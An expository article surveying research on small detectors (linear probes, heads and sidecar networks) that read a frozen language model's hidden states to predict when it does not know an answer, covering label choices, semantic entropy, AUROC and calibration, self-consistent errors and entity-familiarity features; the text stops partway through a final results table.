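# Can a small auxiliary model reliably know what a much larger frozen model does not know?

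## Frozen models, small detectors and what counts as not knowing

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. People now use it to answer all kinds of questions. It tends to answer just as fluently when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so its mistakes are hard to spot. Researchers have tried to spot them with a detector, a much smaller model that reads the large model's internal activity and outputs a score for whether the large model knows the answer, or has answered correctly. They disagree about how far to trust such a score, and some hold that knowledge of a model's limits has to come from the large model itself.

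*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model of about 600 billion parameters. In May 2025 the researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. A detector attached to DeepSeek-V3 would have to give each of these replies a low probability of being correct, but would not have to supply the right date. It would also have to give a high probability when the model had learned the birthday in question, since a detector that gives every birthday a low probability is useless.

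The model's tone cannot replace a detector. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), the small model Gemma 4 E2B answered 100 prompts and sounded assertive in 53 of its 58 correct answers (91.4%) and 38 of its 42 wrong ones (90.5%). This result covers only one model and one set of prompts, but *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the confident tone as a general tendency.

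### Tokens, layers and frozen weights

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

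The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. For a twenty-token question, it therefore computes 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers, before generating any output.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the layers use to multiply and combine these vectors. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every question, while the hidden states change from one question to the next. Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged while the detector trains and runs. One advantage, which *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) points out, is that the large model's outputs stay exactly the same. Another is that the detector needs little extra computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals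 in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) take everything their detector needs from the single pass that produced the answer.

### From a linear probe to a sidecar network

The simplest detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of a hidden state *h* by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

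*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, about one for every two million in an 8-billion-parameter model. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states with labels such as "correct" and "wrong" and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* fits the labels. The probe can only find a single direction in the space of hidden states along which the two groups separate. This limits the probe, but it is also why people find its successes informative. The probe has hardly any capacity to compute anything, so whatever it detects was probably in the hidden state in a fairly plain form.

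A small head adds one layer between the hidden state and the score. The version in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) has 256 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and outputs zero if the sum is negative. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head has about a million parameters. The added layer lets the detector respond to combinations of features that no single direction captures.

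A sidecar network has several layers of its own and usually reads much more than one hidden state. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a sidecar with about 5 million parameters. It reads the last layer's hidden states over the whole question and answer, and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token drew on each earlier one. It compresses both to a fixed size, so the computation it needs does not grow with the length of the answer. They attached it to frozen models of 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, the smallest of which is about 340 times the size of Gnosis. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* uses "sidecar" more loosely, for a logistic classifier on one hidden state, which is structurally a linear probe.

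### What "does not know" can mean

Anyone who trains a detector has to choose a label for it to predict, and "the model does not know" can mean different things. Liu and colleagues use it to mean that the model's answer is wrong. The frozen model writes one answer to each question, and a second model marks it against a reference. Because the label is based on one answer, it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picks birthdays at random, for example, will get about one in 365 right.

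Not knowing can also mean that the model rarely answers the question correctly over many tries. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, sampled eight answers per question from each of five open models, on 791,060 facts about Arab culture, in Arabic and in English. They call a fact known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. When they sampled new answers from one model for about 5,000 of the facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak labels did.

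A model may also not know an answer because none exists. Li and colleagues list several test sets of such questions, covering matters on which scientists have no consensus, future events, unsolved problems and questions that rest on a false assumption. No model can answer these questions, whereas one model may know a particular birthday that another doesn't. A detector trained on unanswerable questions may learn to recognise odd questions, which wouldn't help with Kalai's birthday, because that question is ordinary and has a definite answer.

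### Missing knowledge and open-ended matters

A model can be unsure without lacking any knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a Swedish lake. After the words "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is little doubt about what should follow, so a model that is unsure there is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are fine, so even a perfectly informed model would be unsure. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty in the matter itself is called aleatoric. More information reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which a model can't predict with better than 50% accuracy however much training data it has.

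In question answering, much of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from vague questions. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", where the sensible response is to ask which championship. When a question is clear but concerns an obscure fact, the model should hedge or search instead.

When a frozen model's output probabilities spread over many tokens, the model may lack knowledge, or the text may simply allow many wordings. Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether the model's hidden states distinguish these cases. They took tokens on which a smaller model, such as LLaMA 7B, was unsure, and checked whether LLaMA 65B was confident at the same place in the text. If it was, they classed the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. Linear probes on the frozen smaller model predicted this label well on Wikipedia articles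 and somewhat less well on program code, which the probes had not trained on. To stop the probes from merely copying the smaller model's overall level of uncertainty, the researchers also trained separate probes on tokens where that level was nearly constant. The labels are rough, since the method classes uncertainty about a fact that neither model knows as aleatoric.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops the distinction, arguing that it is not always clear and often makes no practical difference. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept for a system that must choose between searching for a fact and asking users what they meant.

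### Reading ignorance and holding the facts

Whether a small detector can know what a large frozen model does not know depends on what the detector has to do. The modest version of the task assumes that the frozen model has already computed something that differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the detector only has to read it. A more ambitious version requires the detector to store the facts itself and check the model's answer against them.

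The ambitious reading fails for a linear probe because the probe can store so few facts. A birthday is one choice among 365, or about 8.5 bits. If all 4,097 parameters took 16 bits each and stored only birthdays, they would hold fewer than 8,000, with no room for the names. A sidecar network with 5 million parameters could in principle memorise many facts about its training questions, so small size alone does not prove that a detector is reading the large model's state.

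The modest reading looks more plausible because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. Kalai and colleagues make this precise for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Any such model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of these judgments on a test made up half of valid statements and half of false ones. The correction terms are small for facts like birthdays, where every right date has 364 wrong alternatives. So a model may judge statements tolerably well and still generate many false ones. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the model judges well. If the training text never mentioned somebody's birthday, there is no pattern to learn from, and the model's judgments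 fail as well.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could judge a proposed answer. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could state the facts. Their tests of commercial models on real facts suggest that models can do neither when little has been written about a fact, as with old lottery numbers.

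In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the gap is wide. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01, and in 1,000 samples it never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". A linear probe that scored each candidate answer from the model's hidden state ranked "Volvo Buses" first, at 0.47, and "BMW" second to last, at 0.02. The model therefore knows who builds the bus if knowledge is judged by the probe's ranking, but not if it is judged by repeated sampling.

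To flag Kalai's birthday as unknown, a detector only needs to register that no date stands out, not pick the right one out of 365. Gekhman and colleagues caution that a classifier can succeed at flagging wrong answers by picking up uncertainty, without any knowledge of the right answer. Researchers studying what models know have to rule this out, but it is acceptable in a detector of ignorance.

### Two measures of a detector

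The most common metric for a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a frozen model gives two wrong answers and three right ones. The detector gives the wrong answers error scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and the right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.5 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

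Ahdritz and colleagues' probes scored above 0.9 on Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on code by this measure. Aijaz and colleagues applied a linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B before the model had written any tokens, and the probe scored 0.953. Their test was comparatively easy because it included only known facts and facts for which none of the model's eight answers was correct, leaving out everything in between.

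AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.83 if the detector halved them all. Calibration error measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities, by averaging the gap between the stated probability of being correct and the observed share of correct answers. The standard method, set out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), sorts answers into bins by stated probability and weights each bin's gap by the number of answers in it. If the detector gives eight of ten answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and six of the eight are correct, the observed share is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. For the other two answers, if the stated probability is 0.3 and one is correct, the gap is 0.2. The calibration error is then 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also suggests looking at the largest single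 gap, here 0.2, because an average can hide it.

A detector can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a model gets seven questions in ten right, a detector that always outputs 0.7 has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Ghasemabadi and Niu found an example of the reverse when they compared Gnosis with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a model trained to grade answers, on trivia questions put to the frozen model gpt-oss-20B. The two ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82, but the calibration error was 0.17 for Gnosis and 0.59 for the reward model.

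### What people do with the score

When the score falls below a threshold, a system can decline to answer, look the fact up, or pass the question to a stronger model. Liu and colleagues use their detector twice, first to decide whether to search for documents and then to decide whether to trust the answer the model writes when given those documents.

Letting the model reason for longer is the obvious alternative, but it helps little when the model lacks the fact. In tests by Aijaz and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B wrote an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens on Arabic questions about unknown facts, against 561 on known ones, and 99.6% of the tokens spent on unknown facts preceded a wrong answer. Much of that percentage follows from the definition of "unknown", but the definition doesn't explain why the model wrote nearly twice as much. A detector that ran before the reasoning began could save most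 of this effort.

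## Choosing what the detector is trained to predict

A detector learns to predict its labels, so the choice of label determines what "does not know" means in practice. Researchers have used five main kinds of label, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Someone asks a frozen model for the capital of Kazakhstan and samples ten answers. The model answers "Almaty" four times, "Astana" twice, and "It's Astana", "The capital is Astana", "Nur-Sultan" and "Bishkek" once each. The capital is Astana, which was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. Almaty was the capital until 1997. Five of the ten answers therefore name the right city.

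### Grading one answer or many

The simplest label comes from one greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the most probable token at every step. In the example, the greedy answer is "Almaty" because four in ten samples start with that word, while the right answers start in four different ways. The label is therefore "wrong", even though the model names Astana more often than any other city.

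This label requires generating one answer per question and grading it against a reference answer, and a detector may not need many graded answers. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that linear probes on Qwen-3-8B improved little beyond 128 to 256 graded answers when the test questions came from the same data set. The detector learns to predict whether the model's answer is right, which is usually what the user wants to know. But a narrow miss like this one gets the same label as complete ignorance.

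If the model answers a question ten times and gets five right, the detector can train on that fraction, 0.5, as the label. It then learns how reliably the model answers the question, which is useful for decisions made before answering, such as whether to search. This requires generating and grading ten answers per question, and the label is still rough. A model that is right half the time in the long run will get from three to seven out of ten right in about 89% of such tests.

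Training a detector on either label requires wrong answers, and a strong model makes few mistakes on easy questions. To get around this, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters the model so that it becomes unsure on easy questions, then trains a linear probe to predict when the altered model answers correctly. The probe follows the trained self-estimate that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. The paper then applies the probe to the original model on hard questions. The drawback is that the probe is trained on the altered model's hidden states but used on the original model's.

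### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy needs no reference answers. It measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question vary in meaning, and assumes that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation in three steps.

First, the model answers the same question several times, usually ten. Next, a second language model groups the answers by meaning. It takes each answer in turn and checks whether that answer implies, and follows from, an answer in an existing group. If so, the answer joins the group, and otherwise it starts a new one. Provided the second model recognises Nur-Sultan as Astana, the ten answers form groups of five, four and one. Finally, each group's share of the answers, *p*, goes into the formula for entropy:

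*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For the example, *H* = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.33 = 1.36 bits. *H* would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

The grouping affects the result considerably. Counting the six different wordings separately would give 2.32 bits, almost one of which would come from phrasing and the city's two names. If the second model didn't recognise Nur-Sultan as the same city, the result would be 1.72 bits.

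The result also depends on how the researcher samples. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, and a low temperature makes answers agree more. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D", and its token probabilities showed no measurable doubt. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. Ordinary sampling would be very unlikely to produce that spread when one token has nearly all the probability, so the samples presumably came from a higher temperature or a different prompt. Two researchers who both report semantic entropy may therefore label the same question differently.

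### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer by five to ten, which is too much for many live systems. Kossen and colleagues sampled only while preparing the training data. For each question in four question-answering data sets, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy, and stored the hidden states from a single greedy answer. They then split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, placing the boundary so that the values in each group lay as close as possible to the group's average. A linear probe learned to predict a question's group from one hidden state, so it needs no extra samples on a new question.

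The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and data set. They did almost as well when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. One biomedical data set contains many yes-no questions, which allow few meanings, so a probe can do well there just by recognising them.

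In a more convincing experiment, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy by nearly three quarters. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues also trained linear probes on correctness. The two kinds of probe caught wrong answers about equally well on familiar data sets. On data sets left out of training, the entropy-trained probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average. One explanation they offer is that entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world, so a probe trained on correctness may rely on hints such as the subject of the question. Sampling the ten answers still worked better than either probe.

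*KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy labels to choose questions for further training. It labels a question unknown if its semantic entropy is high, and trains a small network to predict this label from a hidden state. The network then sorts a large pool of questions, so that only the unknown ones need reference answers. After training on 5,000 unknown medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.96 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Adding 5,000 known questions to the training set raised the score only to 30.17, whereas training on 10,000 unknown questions raised it to 36.55.

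Their boundary between known and unknown is stricter than it may seem, because a model can be labelled as not knowing a fact if it departs from its usual answer twice in ten tries. They choose the cut-off that brings each entropy value closest to its label of 0 or 1. Any value above 0.5 is closer to 1, so the cut-off comes out near 0.5 on any data. With the natural logarithms they use, ten answers split eight to two have an entropy of 0.50.

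### Answers that are consistently wrong

Now suppose a second frozen model answers "Almaty" all ten times, perhaps because it learned about Kazakhstan mostly from old texts. There is one group, with *p* = 1, so the entropy is 0 and the label is "known". The share of correct answers is also 0. A system that picked training questions by entropy would skip this question, which the model gets wrong every time.

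Tan, Sun and colleagues call such mistakes self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They tested Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, looking for wrong greedy answers where 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. The mistakes that entropy misses therefore make up a larger share of all mistakes as models grow.

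Tan and colleagues also tested detectors on each kind of mistake separately. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying mistakes and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. It fails on self-consistent mistakes because it measures how much answers vary between samples. Its AUROC can drop below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little while these wrong ones do not. Small networks trained to predict correctness from hidden states had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent mistakes, and 0.69 to 0.79 when the test questions came from a different data set.

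The hidden states thus contain some sign of these errors, but a detector can learn it only from labels that mark them as errors. This is a good reason to train on correctness where reference answers exist, even if detectors trained to predict entropy transfer better to new data sets.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Some data sets label the question itself as answerable or unanswerable. This label takes the least work for anyone training a detector, because the people who built the data set wrote it once and it can be used for every model. For the same reason, it doesn't show what a particular model knows. The question about Kazakhstan is labeled answerable whether a model wavers, always answers "Almaty" or always answers "Astana".

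Sometimes "unanswerable" means only that the passage accompanying a question does not contain the answer. SQuAD 2.0, a widely used data set, includes such questions. The question about the capital, for example, would count as unanswerable next to a passage about the Kazakh climate. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used this data set in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* and counted any specific answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, so a model that correctly recalled "Astana" would be labeled wrong. A detector trained this way learns to predict whether the passage supports the answer, which suits a system that must answer from documents but not one that relies on the model's memory.

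### The confidence of a stronger model

The remaining kind of label comes from a second, stronger language model. Ahdritz and colleagues used such labels to distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty that arises because several wordings would fit. They trained their probes on the smaller model, LLaMA 7B, and used LLaMA 30B or 65B only to supply the labels.

The researchers ran both models over Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. At each token, they computed the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities, using the formula above with tokens in place of meanings. If the ten sampled answers about Kazakhstan reflect the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, the entropy at that token is 2.32 bits.

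To keep the probes from merely copying the smaller model's uncertainty, the researchers trained separate probes on one-bit-wide bands of that model's entropy. The main band ran from 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among four to eight equally likely tokens. Within it, they kept two groups of tokens. The first group contained tokens for which the larger model was nearly certain, with entropy below 0.2 bits. The second contained tokens for which the larger model's entropy was within 0.1 bits of the smaller model's. They discarded everything in between. The Kazakhstan question would join the first group if the larger model was nearly sure of "Astana".

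Another easy cue is the preceding token. Almost anything can follow a full stop, for example, so a probe might learn only to spot full stops. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the two groups for each preceding token by randomly removing examples from the larger one.

On Wikipedia, a linear probe on a middle layer then had an AUROC of 0.94 with labels from the 30B model and 0.93 with labels from the 65B model. Simpler methods came nowhere near this:

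| Method, with LLaMA 65B supplying the labels | AUROC on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Best cut-off on the smaller model's entropy | 0.54 |
| Classifier that sees only the preceding token | 0.54 |
| Best cut-off after retraining the smaller model's output layer on the larger model's predictions | 0.66 |
| Linear probe on a middle layer | 0.93 |

On program code, the linear probes scored 0.82 with labels from the 30B model but 0.79 with labels from the 65B model, slightly below the summary figure of "above 0.8". For a pair of smaller models from another family, Pythia, the score was 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code, or 0.75 on code with a later layer.

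A detector in use would also have to classify the tokens that the researchers discarded. When the researchers put those tokens back, the linear probes' AUROC on Wikipedia fell to between 0.80 and 0.83, and about a quarter of the classifications were wrong. These results are a fairer estimate of what such a detector can do, and they are still far better than those of the simple cut-offs.

The larger model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth. Gaps in its knowledge count as open wording, and the label depends on its confidence, whether or not it is right. The token would get the same label whether LLaMA 65B were certain of "Almaty" or of "Astana". The larger model may also have memorised a passage that could have continued in many ways, and nothing in the smaller model could reveal that, so the researchers used new articles.

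The method also leaves out confident mistakes, since a token enters the data only if the smaller model is uncertain. It also requires a stronger model than the one under study, so it can't be used on the strongest model available. The experiment shows that a model's hidden states contain information about which of its uncertainties more knowledge would resolve, but it does not test whether a small model can extract that information from a large one.

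Disagreement among several models of similar size may be a sign of missing knowledge, and detecting it doesn't require a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much of the models' avoidable prediction error this disagreement reveals. They pooled the predictions of similar models, such as ones that differed only in the random choices made during training. Pooling removes the part of the error that corresponds to the models' disagreement, but disagreement doesn't reveal the part that remains.

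Both parts shrink as models grow, but the disagreement shrinks more slowly. The researchers estimate that, for public models, a tenfold increase in size cuts the disagreement by 24% to 37% and the hidden part by 42% to 53%, depending on the model family. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of what a model lacks as the model grows. Like semantic entropy, however, it misses some errors, in this case those that all the models share.

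### Errors in the labels

The accuracy of correctness labels depends on the grading. If "Astana" is the only reference answer, an exact-match grader accepts two of the ten answers about Kazakhstan. A grader that looks for the reference anywhere in the answer accepts four, or five if "Nur-Sultan" is also on the list of accepted names. If the data set dates from 2020 and lists only "Nur-Sultan", this second grader accepts one. The label for the same ten answers therefore ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

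Such errors make a detector look worse than it is. Let *a* be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and *b* the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will appear to have one of

0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, a perfect detector appears to score 0.85. Errors that follow a pattern can instead raise a detector's score. If a grader tends to reject long answers, for instance, a detector can gain by distrusting them too. Earlier research that Srey and colleagues review found that answer length can distort comparisons between detectors in this way.

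Salehmohamed and colleagues combine several graders. Their program first checks whether the model's answer contains the reference answer. This check would wrongly accept "Almaty, not Astana" when the reference answer is "Astana". If the check finds no match, the program compares the two answers by meaning and accepts the model's answer if the similarity is at least 0.72. For unanswerable questions, it looks for phrases such as "cannot determine". A separate language model also judges each answer, and its verdict is the main label. The graders disagree mostly on paraphrases and partly supported answers.

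Srey and colleagues checked automatic graders against a person on 100 answers from each of three data sets. On science questions, ROUGE-L matched the person's grades 55% of the time, and a language model acting as judge matched them 94% of the time. On questions about less well-known people and things, the figures were 95% for ROUGE-L and 97% for the judge, so a grader that works on one data set may fail on another. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC, but they had an advantage because the judge's labels also served as the ground truth in these experiments. The judge marked every claim from longer texts about books as true, and the researchers switched to a different judge for such texts.

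The prompt's wording also affects the labels, because it changes both the answers and the hidden states. Srey and colleagues had two models answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning did not make the answers less accurate, but the probes were generally worst at telling right answers from wrong ones after one sentence of reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning recovered only part of the loss. On mathematics problems, however, reasoning improved both the answers and the probes for one model, Gemma-3-12B. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers as the default. Changing the prompt later means collecting new labels and testing the detector again.

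## Which gaps in knowledge show in the large model's internal state

Whatever label it is trained on, a detector can learn to predict it only if the large model's hidden states differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. For facts about people, places and works, researchers have traced much of this difference to how familiar the model is with the name in the question. Familiarity is a good but imperfect guide to whether the model knows the answer.

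### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

They found that recall takes three steps. In the early layers, the feed-forward steps add facts about the subject to the hidden state of its last token, here "Music". They add many facts because "is owned by" comes later in the text and cannot affect this hidden state. Next, information from the words "is owned by" moves to the last token of the prompt, so that its hidden state reflects which fact is needed. Finally, attention steps in the upper layers copy the matching fact from the subject to the last token, and the model outputs "Apple".

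To see which facts the subject's hidden state contained, the researchers fed that state into the model's output layer, as if the model had to choose its next token there. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The researchers then blocked attention from the last token to the subject, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

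When the subject is unfamiliar, the early layers add little information about it, which leaves little for the later layers to copy. The model must still output a token, so it produces one that fits the rest of the prompt, such as the name of some company. A detector could look for the lack of facts at the subject's last token, the weaker flow of information to the end of the prompt, or the spread of probability over many companies.

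### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that models also represent whether an entity is familiar. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature and may be active or inactive on a given token.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the other names. They then looked for features active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse.

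The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Such features separated known from unknown names best in the middle layers.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally declined to answer some of the questions, but it declined almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name feature to its hidden states. It declined far fewer when they altered its weights so that no layer could write to that feature. The feature also affected recall, since adding it reduced later layers' attention to the name, even when the name was well known.

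However, the researchers used strong interventions, adding vectors about twice as long as the hidden states. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it does in normal use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict mistakes when the model does answer. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, a single feature read just before the answer predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed matters, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A linear probe can combine thousands of such signals, so it should be able to do better.

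### Refusing by default

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and described it in March 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the model something. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model respond.

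The model apologises and says it has no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays, but it answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened these features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave unsure answers such as "Hypothetical".

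Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions that did work required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can also fail in normal use. When the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. The features can therefore be active when the model knows something about Karpathy but not what he wrote.

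### Estimating the risk from the question

Familiarity shows at the name itself, so a detector can use it before the model writes anything. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small network on the hidden state of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the request. Across 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarising and translation, the network predicted with an average accuracy of 84% whether the response would be good. When they asked the model directly whether it could respond accurately, it nearly always answered yes.

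The 84% figure probably overstates how well the detector works, because the researchers labelled only responses on which three automatic measures agreed, which removed many borderline cases. Much of what the detector learned was also specific to its training task. After training on translation, it classified only 37.5% of question-answering cases correctly.

In another test, the detector had to distinguish BBC headlines from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, from headlines published in 2024, after the model's release. It was right 80% of the time. The researchers matched the two groups for length and meaning, but the 2024 headlines may still contain names and events that reveal their date. If so, the detector could have succeeded by recognising recent news rather than the model's unfamiliarity with it.

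Some of the risk also comes from questions that are hard for any model. When Ji and colleagues predicted Llama 2's question-answering errors from the hidden states of Mistral 7B instead of Llama 2's own, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) still finds that using a model's own state gives an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where two models differ.

### Mistakes about familiar people

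*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes associated errors, which depend on what the model has learned about the subject, from unassociated errors, which do not. In the paper's example of an associated error, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, and the model may know a lot about Obama, but it has learned to associate him with Chicago because the two names often occur together. If it completes the same sentence about an obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland", the error is unassociated, because the model is probably just guessing a city.

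The test facts came from Wikidata and covered four relations between people and their details: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Each has a single answer that is hard to guess from the person's name. Every person and relation became a prompt such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", and LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each completed 12,293 of these prompts. A program compared the answers with Wikidata, and another language model judged those that did not match exactly.

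To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. They classed an error as associated if its change was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it was below. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated.

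The model's hidden states were similar for associated errors and correct answers. The subject's hidden states had about the same length in both cases, but were up to 5% shorter for unassociated errors. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden states at the end of the prompt had spread out in many directions for both correct answers and associated errors, because the model had added information specific to each person. For unassociated errors, they stayed closer together and mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared.

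The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
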